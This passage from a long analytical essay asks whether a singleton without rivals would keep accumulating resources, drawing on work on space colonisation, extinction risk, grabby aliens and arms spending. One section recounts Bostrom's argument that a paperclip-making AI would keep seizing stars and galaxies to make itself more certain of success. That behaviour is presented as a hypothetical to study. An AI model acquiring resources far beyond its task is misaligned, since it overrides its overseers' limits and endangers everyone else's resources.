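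In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that good values might be at a disadvantage even if AIs reliably served whatever values their owners gave them. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which only those with good values would object to. An agent that doesn't care what its descendants value needn't spend resources on preventing value drift. Some values may simply be easier to persuade people of, and an agent that never stops to reflect may get ahead even while making mistakes by its own standards.

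Carlsmith worries most about "locusts", which might burn a galaxy just to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even making paperclips, would be reluctant to do the same. He concedes that he can choose any opponent he likes for this example. It would be surprising if no possible values had an advantage over good ones, but real competition may never produce values that do.

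A small model from the online debate about the assumption illustrates the losses from this reluctance. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to the amounts burned. If both want galaxies for other purposes, each does best to burn half its holding and ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy.

If one of them is a locust that burns everything it has, the other ends up with the most by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy. It then wins 29% of the new galaxy and has 0.59 of a galaxy in total. If it burned everything too, it would win half of the new galaxy but have only 0.5 in total. So it can match the locust's share of new territory only by ending up with less to use.

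In Shulman's story there are many galaxies, and each new one is a base for reaching others, so burning a lot of resources early on can gain more than it uses up. Towards the end this is no longer true, and the Eudaimonians do better to slow down and let the Locusts have more of the last galaxies.

### What the frontier leaves behind

Robin Hanson, who had modelled the race to colonise space, accepted Shulman's plan with two conditions. He agreed that a civilisation that controls much of the frontier at the start can control much of the resources left at the end. But it must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis only once it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much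 patience.

Hanson's reply also implies that an agent that expands first can switch to spending on what it values at different times in different places. The inhabitants of a star far behind a fast-moving frontier can do little for the probes at the front, so they can start spending while the frontier is still advancing. They might still beam energy or research results forward, but these would be worth less as the distance grew.

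In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson suggests that if colonists devoted everything to the chase, they would leave these regions with wrecked seeds, abandoned colonies and few of the best resources. He compares the result to a forest after a wildfire that has consumed the kindling and left the slow-burning trunks. But colonists can sometimes divert a tiny fraction of resources at oases far behind the front and still stay competitive for a long time. A few who stay at each oasis will soon develop it, and even if colonists stay at only a few oases, they can later resettle the others nearby.

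In this model, conquering a moderately developed oasis uses far more resources than it yields, so the first settlers can keep out invaders indefinitely. The regions behind the frontier therefore belong to the descendants of whoever left colonists there. This could help the Eudaimonians, who, unlike a pure Locust, have a reason to leave colonists behind.

But the people who stay won't necessarily have good values. Competition at the frontier works weakly against leaving anyone behind. Hanson infers that the habits of those who stay could be somewhat arbitrary, since competition did not shape them. He claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

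### Values that cannot wait

The Eudaimonians can postpone happy lives because, by their standards, nothing bad happens while they wait. In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that agents who also want to prevent suffering are in a harder position. He compares two groups that both value things like pleasure. The first counts nothing as bad, while the second counts suffering as bad. If the second group expanded and considered only how to create value, it would expect to cause *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value. Buhler calls the ratio *x*/10 its "disvalue penalty". The first group has a penalty of zero and can start expanding at once, while the second has to spend time and resources on caution.

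An agent that wants to prevent suffering can't leave all of that work until after it has expanded. Buhler accepts that some tasks can wait, such as working out how to create happy minds without incidental suffering, and he thinks Shulman's argument works better for agents with purely positive values. But probes might run programs that are useful for expansion and that suffer, and no later policy would undo this. A war with another civilisation could be terrible, so the agent has to prepare to avoid one before the two meet. It also has to guard its goals from the start, because a small error or one malicious hacker may be enough to turn a mind that wants to create happiness into one that creates misery.

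He adds that people who care about suffering are often sceptical about settling space at all, and may mind suffering they cause more than suffering they fail to prevent. If they join a less scrupulous group and press it to be careful, they slow it down, so he expects the group to sideline them.

How much the programs inside probes matter depends on their scale. A reader of Shulman's 2012 argument asked him what would follow if every probe that ran out of energy felt something like death by starvation. Shulman answered that probes would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. He thought that even if their control programs were about as miserable as possible, the happy lives created later would use so many more resources that the conclusion would hardly change.

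That is a good answer for someone who weighs suffering against happiness at a fixed rate, but not for an agent that refuses to cause extreme suffering however much happiness would follow. It also leaves out war and corrupted goals, which could affect far more than the probes. Buhler says he is deeply uncertain how strong the effect would be. He does establish that Shulman's plan requires the least sacrifice from agents that have nothing to avoid while expanding.

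### The same plan without a rival

Most of these difficulties come from having to keep up with a rival. Without Locusts, the Eudaimonians do not have to travel at top speed or use methods they find repugnant. In the small model above, a sole owner would burn only what the journey required and could end up with nearly two galaxies, while two rivals who each burned half their holdings would end up with one and a half in total.

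Without rivals, a singleton would also lose little by being cautious. As the universe expands, each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. But if probes can reach 10 billion light-years and that radius shrinks by about one light-year per year, a rough calculation suggests that a 1,000-year delay would lose only about three ten-millionths of the reachable volume. A singleton could spend those years testing its probes and looking for ways to run them without suffering.

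Such an agent would still have to decide how much suffering to risk, but it would no longer lose territory to less scrupulous rivals. A reader of Buhler's earlier post, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, imagined a civilisation that can reach the highest level of technology only by covering half of its planets with computer chips, which it hates doing. In a race, it must either do this or be at the mercy of those who will. A singleton could make do with lesser technology.

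Having no rivals could also lead a power to delay spending. The same energy allows more computation at lower temperatures, so a power might plan to draw energy from a star system over trillions of years. Shulman noted that the need for defence might interfere with very long plans like this. A power whose resources nobody could take would be free to wait for temperatures to fall.

Patience also matters differently without rivals. In a race, an agent that stops expanding early loses ground, so more patient agents come to hold more of the frontier. A singleton that stops early gives up stars it might have reached, but it still spends what it has on its goals. It would do worse if it waited millions of years and its goals changed in the meantime.

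That danger remains when the rivals are gone. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* distinguishes competition between civilisations from competition within one. A lone civilisation faces only internal competition, which continues unless it fixes its values early. For civilisations that don't, the post considers internal competition much more important than competition with others. A commenter objected that strong selection for expansion seems to need many diverse agents competing over a long period. A tightly unified world power might contain few such agents at the start, but expansion could create them.

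Hanson's account of a central government suggests when this would happen. If every colonist had nearly the same personality and worked to stop neighbours, descendants and future selves from departing from it, their shared preferences could determine how fast they colonised, even if they wanted to go slowly. While the centre was still growing or innovating quickly, it could send richer and more advanced forces after any colonists who broke away. As its growth slowed, breakaway colonists would become harder to catch, and once enough varied colonists were far enough out, the centre's threats and rewards would no longer reach them in time. A singleton would therefore have to secure its colonists' goals before it lost the power to overrule them.

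Sending the final instructions later, as Shulman suggests, doesn't remove the problem. The probes still have to keep their commitment to obey, and the senders still have to keep their own goals. A forged order could also redirect every probe that accepted it.

Perfect copying is also not enough if the agent has to learn as it grows. A reader of Buhler's post cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that lasting progress needs an open society whose members can criticise its ideas and correct its errors. If he is right, a singleton that protected its goals by forbidding criticism might also stop learning how to achieve them. An agent can learn some things without changing its goals, as when a probe improves its engines without reconsidering why it travels. But learning is harder to separate from goals when the goal is something like a rich and happy life, because learning more about minds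 may change what the agent takes those words to mean.

For an agent that cares about its present goals, losing them for good is much like losing everything, so the yearly chance of losing them acts like a hazard rate. To have a 90% chance of keeping its goals for 10 billion years, the agent would need to hold that rate to about one in 95 billion. If the rate were higher, the agent should start spending sooner, even if nothing could destroy it. It would have reason to start even sooner if its altered successor were likely to cause suffering, because it would then expect to leave behind something worse than nothing.

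## How far would natural dangers and plain uncertainty keep it accumulating?

In the saving examples, the hazard rate was fixed. In practice, an agent can use resources to reduce some dangers. It can deflect an asteroid, store food for the dark years after a huge volcanic eruption, or settle a second planet in case it loses the first. Dangers like these give a power without rivals a reason to keep building reserves, but a danger that no resources can reduce is a reason to start spending sooner.

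Vacuum decay is the clearest candidate for an unavoidable danger. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if a bubble of a lower state ever formed, it would grow at the speed of light, destroying whatever it reached before any warning could arrive. Humans also could not at present avoid or defend against some other sufficiently large catastrophes, as *Extinction of the human species* notes, but a more capable agent might be able to.

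### How often would nature wipe out humanity?

The earlier examples used a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, which is also the firmest upper bound that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) put on the natural risk of human extinction in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Adding up the known dangers would have missed unknown ones, so they assumed a constant yearly risk and estimated its upper bound from how long humanity has survived. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, their chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the risk is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers this second bound to 1 in 870,000.

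One objection is that only survivors can make this calculation. If a species needs a long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long record of survival behind them, however dangerous their world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that some chance step, such as the origin of language, must happen before anyone can study the record. Suppose the step takes a million years on average but species typically die out after 1,000 years. The few species that reach the step will do so unusually quickly, in about 1,000 years, and will see a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high risk. In this model, the bias weakens the firmest bound by a factor of at most about 1.2.

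The bound fails if the step always takes close to 200,000 years. The paper calls this implausible, partly because modern behaviour did not appear everywhere at once. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The frequency of known catastrophes is also consistent with a low risk. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate, but most of them probably don't threaten the whole species. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

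A singleton with telescopes and stored food should survive natural dangers at least as well as people with stone tools did. But past survival is no evidence about dangers that did not exist then. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the extinction risk that year was still more than four times the firmest upper bound on annual natural risk. A singleton would have no rival states to fight, but it could still have accidents with its own technology.

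### Dangers that could destroy everything at once

Our planet's survival is poor evidence about dangers that leave no survivors, because we could only be living on a planet that escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence without this bias. Some physicists had worried that planets might collapse into black holes or turn into "strange matter". If this had happened to another planet in the solar system, astronomers would still detect the planet's mass through its pull on its neighbours. It has not happened to any of them in 4.6 billion years. Very old stars, which should capture the particles responsible more easily than planets do, have also survived.

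This method can't detect vacuum decay, because we would see another world destroyed only at the moment the bubble reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, it would have destroyed most regions of space before planets could form that late, so most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. By comparing the Earth's date with estimates of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years.

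In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Adrian Kent objected to the first published version of the argument. An asteroid or a supernova can sterilise a planet only after the planet exists. If these disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the rate can't be inferred from the formation date. The objection is correct, but it has little force against the longer version, in which Kent is thanked for spotting loopholes and the formation date is applied specifically to vacuum decay. A bubble of vacuum decay prevents planets from forming later in the region it has swept through, so the formation date can help in estimating how often such bubbles occur.

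A risk of one in a billion a year is negligible for a civilisation planning a few thousand years ahead. But if the risk were as high as the bound allows, an agent that wants to settle galaxies over 10 billion years would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving that long. The actual risk may be far lower, or zero, but we can't conclude from the bound alone that an agent could safely put off all its spending until the end of such a plan.

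### Could a singleton afford to take its time?

If natural dangers are small, a power without rivals needn't rush to become strong. Bostrom makes this point with his "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, a set of capabilities is above the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to risks that could end its future.

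A singleton far below the threshold, for example one with a tiny population, could easily be wiped out by bad luck. Bostrom thinks a singleton above the threshold would almost certainly keep gaining capability until it reached an extremely high level. He thinks the threshold is low and that humanity's present technology is well above it. A wise singleton with that technology could first improve its education and decision-making, and develop dangerous technologies only after a long review. He suggests that people with stone axes and fire may have been above the threshold 20,000 years ago, although no singleton could realistically have formed then. One member of the reading group objected that these people lacked writing and most of the accumulated knowledge behind human power today. Another replied that they had still spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did.

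The survival record gives a rough estimate of the risk of going slowly. Under the firmest bound, a pause of 1,000 years would carry at most a 7% risk of natural extinction, and a pause of 10,000 years at most 51%. If the annual risk is 1 in 870,000, those figures fall to about 0.1% and 1%. So Bostrom's case for patience is strong for pauses of centuries, but for much longer ones it depends on the true risk being well below the firmest bound.

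The threshold concerns what a singleton could achieve, so a singleton above it might still neglect an avoidable danger. It has no outside competitor to force it to correct a bad policy, as Bostrom notes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). If it failed to build an asteroid defence, nobody else would build one.

### How much would protection cost?

Suppose an agent would have a 63% chance of losing everything during its planning horizon if it did nothing to protect itself. This is the risk from a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year over 14,000 years. Suppose also that each 1% of its resources it puts into protection divides the hazard by *e*, or about 2.7. It spends the rest on its final goal at an even rate for as long as it survives, and the value it gets is linear in what it spends. These numbers are only illustrative.

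If it puts *x*% into protection, the total hazard over the horizon is *H* = *e*^(−*x*). On average, the agent survives for a fraction (1 − *e*^(−*H*))/*H* of the horizon, so compared with an agent in a perfectly safe world that needs no protection, it achieves

value = (1 − *x*/100) × (1 − *e*^(−*H*))/*H*

| Share put into protection | Chance of losing everything | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 63% |
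| 1% | 31% | 83% |
| 2% | 13% | 92% |
| 3.9% | 2% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.005% | 90% |

The best share to spend on protection is about 3.9%, which leaves a 2% risk. The agent could almost eliminate that risk, but the extra protection would take more from its goal than it would save. If all the value came at the end of the horizon, a loss at any time would wipe out all of it, so the agent would do best to spend about 4.6% and accept a 1% risk.

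A much greater danger raises the best share only modestly. If the unprotected hazard is a hundred times as high, the best share is 8.4%. If the agent faces a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year for 10 billion years, it is about 17%. Because each further 1% divides the hazard by *e*, the best share grows only with the logarithm of the danger.

This depends on protection staying effective as the agent adds more of it. Spreading across planets is one kind that could. Suppose that each settled planet has an independent 1 in 14,000 chance each year of losing its whole population, and that survivors elsewhere take about 1,000 years to resettle it. The chance of losing everything is then about 1 in 110,000 a year with two planets, 1 in a million with three, and 1 in 150 million with five. But if one event could strike several planets at once, adding more would help much less.

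Protection may also require more resources. If the agent had to use 10% of its resources, instead of 1%, each time it divided the hazard by *e*, it would do best to put about 14% into protection and accept a 22% risk. That would still leave 86% for its goal.

An unavoidable danger lowers the best share, because the agent may still lose what it has protected. Over a horizon of 10 billion years, the best share falls from 3.9% to about 2.3% if, besides the avoidable danger in the table, vacuum decay is as frequent as Tegmark and Bostrom's bound allows.

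### What if the goal is already met?

The agent in this example limits its protection because it has another use for its resources. If we remove the factor (1 − *x*/100) from the formula, more protection is always better, so the best share is 100%. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine with an easily met goal could be in this position.

Suppose its only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It builds a factory, makes them and then has no use for a larger factory. But it can't be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted, some paperclips may be faulty, or its memory of making them may be false. It can reduce these doubts by counting again, inspecting each paperclip and building more computers to look for overlooked mistakes. Each step makes success slightly more likely, and it values no other use of the resources. *Superintelligence 12*, the same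 reading group's guide to this part of the book, gives a version with ten paperclips, in which trying to become more certain is always worth more than stopping.

Getting more resources for this could also take little investment, since one self-copying probe could start settling the galaxies and bring in vastly more than the agent spent on it. Bostrom therefore thinks that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could have reason to gather distant resources, to work out how best to use the planet and to fortify it.

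The earlier conclusion that a singleton with bounded value would stop accumulating once it reached its ceiling assumes that the singleton knows it has reached the ceiling and will stay there. If it is only almost sure, it may keep accumulating in case it is wrong.

Even a small loss from each round of checking can make the agent stop, if checking works well. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent begins with a doubt of one in a thousand, and each round divides the doubt by *e* but loses a billionth of the value of success. The agent does best to stop after 14 rounds. If each round loses only 10⁻³⁰, it does best to stop after 62. But some doubts may shrink much more slowly. If *n* rounds only divide the doubt by *n*, the agent stops after about 1,000 rounds with the larger loss and about 30 trillion with the smaller one. So any such loss eventually makes this agent stop, but perhaps only after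 it has used a great many stars.

An agent might stop checking its work because a second goal needs the same resources, or because it dislikes disturbing the world. Checking could also put the goal at risk. If the agent wants its paperclips to go on existing, a vast new network of checking machines might malfunction and destroy them, and the agent should stop building once this is more likely than an undiscovered mistake. Without such reasons, a preference for saving resources that only breaks ties would not stop it, because one more check would always make success slightly more likely, so the options would never tie.

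Another possibility is to build an agent that accepts being "sure enough". Widening the goal to anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips does not achieve this, because the agent can still doubt that it has hit the wider target. Bostrom also considers an agent that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. This agent can stop, but it has no reason to prefer a modest plan. If the first such plan it finds is to turn the galaxy into paperclip inspectors, it will accept that plan.

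An agent that chose whichever plan used the fewest resources while having at least a 95% chance of success would probably build one factory and stop. The count has to include whatever the plan takes over later, since otherwise launching a self-copying probe would seem to use almost no resources. Several members of the reading group pointed out that people already decide in roughly this way, settling for a good enough answer because more thought takes time and they have other things to do. One member replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that somebody who designs a mind from scratch could give it a single goal to maximise.

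Bostrom's argument is much stronger for a machine with a single goal than for a world government with many. A government that wants schools, music and safe cities has less to spend on them each time it orders another count, whereas the machine gives up nothing it values unless its designers penalize it for using resources.

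## Would the possibility of unknown aliens force it to keep arming?

A singleton is without rivals only within the reach of its power. Two singletons that start too far apart to affect each other may meet if both expand, and each would then face a competitor again. Assadi acknowledges this in a note to his account of how a civilisation might escape competitive pressure. He credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the same problem arises every time civilisations from different planets meet, and sets the problem aside to limit the scope of his paper.

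Someone in the audience raised the same worry after Carlsmith's 2025 talk, that a civilisation which protects what it values by restraining competition at home might end up weaker than aliens who never held back. Carlsmith agreed that if it was going to meet fully grown power-maximisers, it would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race. Another questioner suggested that a civilisation can beat alien locusts only if it starts with more resources, so it should work out how likely they are, accept that risk of defeat and live by its own values.

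The second attitude is less defeatist than it sounds, and it is the best policy under some estimates of the danger. Whether it is best depends on how likely a meeting with aliens is, how soon it would happen, and how many resources it takes to hold territory against an attacker.

### The chance that nobody else exists

Most estimates of the number of alien civilisations start from the Drake equation. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins and how long a civilisation stays detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor and get a galaxy with many civilisations, which makes it seem paradoxical that we have seen no sign of any.

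Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each uncertain factor. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each factor, the chance per star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is less than 10⁻⁴³. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small together.

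The real uncertainty is far wider, mainly because nobody knows how easily life starts. Sandberg and colleagues model the rate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Combining this with ranges for the other factors, they get a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for failed searches for signals from nearby stars barely changes these figures. Accounting for the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raises them to 99.6% and 85%, if settlement is feasible.

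The result depends heavily on the width of that bell curve. Even if every other factor takes its most optimistic value from the literature, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is 32%. By a rough calculation, narrowing the curve from 50 orders of magnitude to 10 would reduce this to between 1% and 2%. The paper defends the wide curve on the grounds that chemists know very little about the first steps of life. It also estimates the chances without the curve, by drawing each factor at random from published estimates. This method gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

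These figures do not quite fit a singleton's situation. The Drake equation counts civilisations that exist at a given time, whereas a singleton with a plan lasting billions of years could also meet civilisations that have not yet begun. But many civilisations in the observable universe are too far away ever to reach it, and others would never try.

### Estimating when expanding civilisations would meet

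In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) deal only with civilisations that expand. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it holds, prevents newcomers like us from arising there and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. They estimate each of their model's three unknowns from something we can observe.

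The first is how quickly the chance of advanced life rises with time. The model assumes that life must pass through several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows like *t*ⁿ. Cancer follows the same pattern, since a cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous. The timing of events on Earth gives a rough value for *n*. Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years, and *n* hard steps would on average divide this into *n* + 1 equal parts. The roughly 1.1 billion years that remain suggest about four steps, but the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle value.

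With six steps, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely. 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long, so we would expect most civilisations to appear far in the future, around small, long-lived stars. Humanity therefore seems strangely early. The paper's explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that starts in empty space must start before then.

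The second unknown is how often grabby civilisations arise, which the paper estimates by treating the present date as a random draw from the dates at which they begin. The paper argues that this works even if humans never expand, just as you can judge a planet's gravity by how high you could jump, even if you never do. The third unknown is how fast they travel. Slow civilisations would appear as enormous patches in our sky, and we see none. This is less surprising if they travel at more than about half the speed of light, because most of those close enough for us to see would already have arrived and prevented us from existing.

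On these estimates, grabby civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Very early meetings are unlikely. In one of the two cases the paper details, only 1% of grabby civilisations meet another within 19 million years of starting out. In the other, which assumes twelve hard steps and faster expansion, 1% do so within 6 million years. A singleton that stayed at home would have at least twice as long, since it would not be travelling to meet anyone.

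Critics have questioned each part of this argument. In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the idea that evolution passed through some hard steps, but Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reports that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged it in 2025. If the steps were not hard, humanity's early appearance is less surprising, and the model loses the main observation it was meant to explain. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the evidence on speed. Expanding machines might leave only faint traces, so an apparently untouched sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility and accept that they could not then infer the speed. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that the picture fits poorly with the Cosmological Principle,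 which holds that no large region of the universe is special, although astronomers could in principle test it by searching distant galaxies.

Carlsmith's doubts are more general. He called the reasoning in the grabby aliens paper "very fancy" and preferred the simpler explanation that the sky looks empty because life is very rare and the universe is very big. He would not be surprised if nobody else were within reach, though he added that he could be wrong.

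A simpler model shows what the two sides disagree about. Kipping drops the hard steps and assumes that expanding civilisations start at a constant rate per galaxy once the universe is old enough. The fraction of the universe they have filled by now is

filled fraction = 1 − *e*^(−*X*)

where *X* is proportional to the starting rate. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full today at a rate of about one per million galaxies. If the rate were ten times lower, the formula gives about 7%, and if it were ten times higher, 99.9%. So a universe that is now partly full, where humanity could begin in an empty region and still have neighbours to meet, requires a rate within about two orders of magnitude.

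Someone who thought the rate equally likely to fall in any of thirty orders of magnitude would give that band a probability of about 7%. The argument from human earliness is meant to show that the rate is probably inside the band. Someone who accepts that argument would therefore think the chance of a meeting high, while someone who shares Carlsmith's doubts could put it at a few per cent or less.

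### Can a defender hold a star cheaply?

If holding territory took far fewer resources than seizing it, a singleton would have little to fear from aliens. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that war in space is "defence-dominant" in this sense at about 80%. Distances in space are vast, and reaching a target quickly takes a lot of resources. Whoever gets to a star first could therefore protect it with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker were willing to send far more. On this view, letting locusts expand unopposed would lose about 20% of the future's value on average, roughly the expected loss if they take everything in the one case in five where defence is not dominant.

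The same reader gave the main counterargument, which is that the most efficient structures to build in space may be huge and slow to move, making them easy to hit. A kilogram of matter travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as three megatons of TNT, so an attacker with good aim might not need to send much. The defender could build smaller, more mobile structures, but then it would get less from each star, even if nobody ever attacked.

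An attacker might also be able to start a destructive chain reaction, by making a star explode, collapsing it into a black hole or setting off vacuum decay. Based on what well-informed people had said, the reader thought it about 40% likely that some agent in our universe could cause something like vacuum decay. Another commenter found it contradictory to believe this and still call space defence-dominant. The reader replied that the term was about whether an attacker can seize resources, and vacuum decay would leave none for anyone. Even if space is defence-dominant in that sense, a singleton that wants to keep its galaxies has to worry about their destruction as well as their capture.

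Vacuum decay would usually be a strange thing to want, but another commenter described a possible motive. An agent that wants to use its resources quickly might set off the decay inside its own territory. The outer part would then survive only a short time, so rivals who want to use it slowly would have less reason to fight over it. Hanson and colleagues also mention a civilisation that triggers the decay soon after it arises. More weapons would not help against vacuum decay, so the possibility is a reason to spend sooner.

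Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that space favours the defender. His caution has some support from experience on Earth, where informed commentators still dispute the theory of offence and defence after decades of scholarship, according to *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*. The balance may also depend on how much the two sides invest. *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, when the two sides invest more, this tends to help the attacker if investment is low and the defender if it is high. If war in space followed this pattern, a small defence might achieve very little, so a singleton would do best to build either a large defence or none.

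### How much should it spend on arms?

A simple contest model gives a rough answer. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose the singleton puts a share *A* of its resources into arms before it knows whether it will meet anyone. The chance of a meeting is *p*. If a rival comes, the singleton keeps *A*/(*A* + *B*) of what it has left, where *B* is the rival's effective strength. *B* = 1 means that the attack is a match for arms worth everything the singleton owns. If attacking takes a hundred times as many resources as defending, a rival that commits as much as the singleton owns has *B* = 0.01. With linear value, the singleton expects

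value = (1 − *A*) × [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *A*/(*A* + *B*)]

The best share is √(*pB*(1 + *B*)) − *B*, or zero if this is negative.

| Chance of a meeting | Rival's strength *B* | Best share for arms | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 41% | 17% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 9% | 82% |
| 50% | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 6% | 87% |
| 10% | 1 | 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 95% |

If a meeting is certain and the rival is strong, the singleton should arm heavily, and even then it can expect to keep only 17% of its resources for its goals. If the chance of a meeting is 10%, it should not arm at all against the same rival, which is the resigned questioner's policy. The first 1% it put into arms would save only about 1% of its resources if the rival came, and would be wasted the other 90% of the time. Against the weaker rival, arming is worthwhile because 2% of its resources is enough to save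 more than two thirds of the rest.

In general, the singleton should arm only if *B* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of a meeting. Even then, the best share to spend on arms is limited, however strong or weak the rival is. It is at most about 2.6% at a 10% chance of a meeting, at most about 15% at a 50% chance, and less than half when a meeting is certain. So an unlikely rival cannot justify devoting most of a singleton's resources to arms, at least if the singleton values resources linearly.

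An agent whose value rises more slowly than its resources would spend a little more on arms, because avoiding the loss of everything matters more to it than small savings. If value grows with the square root of resources and the chance of meeting the strong rival is 10%, the best share of resources to spend on arms is about 1% instead of zero.

The singleton's size when the rival arrives also matters. Suppose it has stayed in one galaxy while a rival has taken 100,000. If the rival uses 1% of its galaxies for the attack, and attacking takes a hundred times the resources that defending does, *B* is 10. The singleton should then arm only if a meeting is more than 91% likely. Even if a meeting were certain, it would put 49% of its resources into arms and could expect to keep only about 2% for its goals. For a singleton with distant ambitions, the possibility of aliens may therefore be a better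 reason to expand early than to stockpile weapons, though expanding might also provoke a war.

### Treaties, deterrence and warning

The model assumes that every meeting leads to a fight, but Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilisations that meet would fight or keep peaceful borders. In the worst row of the table, the singleton ends up with 17% of its resources, so it would gain from any settlement that left it with more. Many rivals would also prefer a border to a war that would use up many resources. Even a locust might accept a border if conquest would use up more than it gained, unless, as in Carlsmith's example, it liked building weapons for their own sake.

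A treaty would be hard to check. If the two sides were still 10 million light-years apart, each would see only what the other was doing 10 million years earlier, and a promise to disarm could be out of date long before it arrived.

The model also leaves out deterrence. Its rival always takes a share, however much it loses in the attack, but a real rival that expected to lose more than it gained would have no reason to attack. A small force could then protect everything. The singleton might even deter a stronger rival by making sure that a conqueror would find only ruins, though this might not deter a locust that burns galaxies anyway.

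How much the singleton must spend on arms depends most on whether it has to arm before it knows if a rival exists. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that sets out from a billion light-years away at half the speed of light takes 2 billion years to arrive. Light from its departure takes 1 billion, so the singleton could have a billion years of warning. At 99% of the speed of light, it would have about 10 million. Either is long enough to build an enormous arsenal, if the singleton keeps watch and still has the materials.

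Some ways of spending would leave those materials intact. A star shines whether or not anyone uses its light, so a singleton could use the light for its goals today and switch to building weapons if it saw something coming. It should be slower to break up stars or use fuel it could not replace. In the earlier saving examples, agents switched to spending after a few thousand years, and even on the grabby aliens estimates, a meeting within that time is very unlikely. A singleton has little to fear from aliens if it wants a good life on one planet for the next million years, but it has much more at stake if it hopes to hold thousands of galaxies for 10 billion years.

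If alien expansion is hard to see, warning could come much later. Hanson and colleagues suggest looking for long, faint circular arcs in the sky, which would mark the borders between regions aliens have changed and regions they have not reached. Better telescopes would therefore be one of the first defences worth building, and they would use a tiny part of a singleton's income. The later the telescopes were likely to detect an approaching rival, the more a standing force would be worth.

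## Could it keep its own parts and members from defecting?

Even if a singleton searched space and found no other civilizations, it would still have to guard against defection by its own soldiers, governors and machines. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent internal threats as well as external ones. If it can do so with a small, steady share of its income, it can spend most of the rest on its goals. But if that share rises as the singleton expands, more territory could leave it with less to spend on them.

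### Insiders and distant governors

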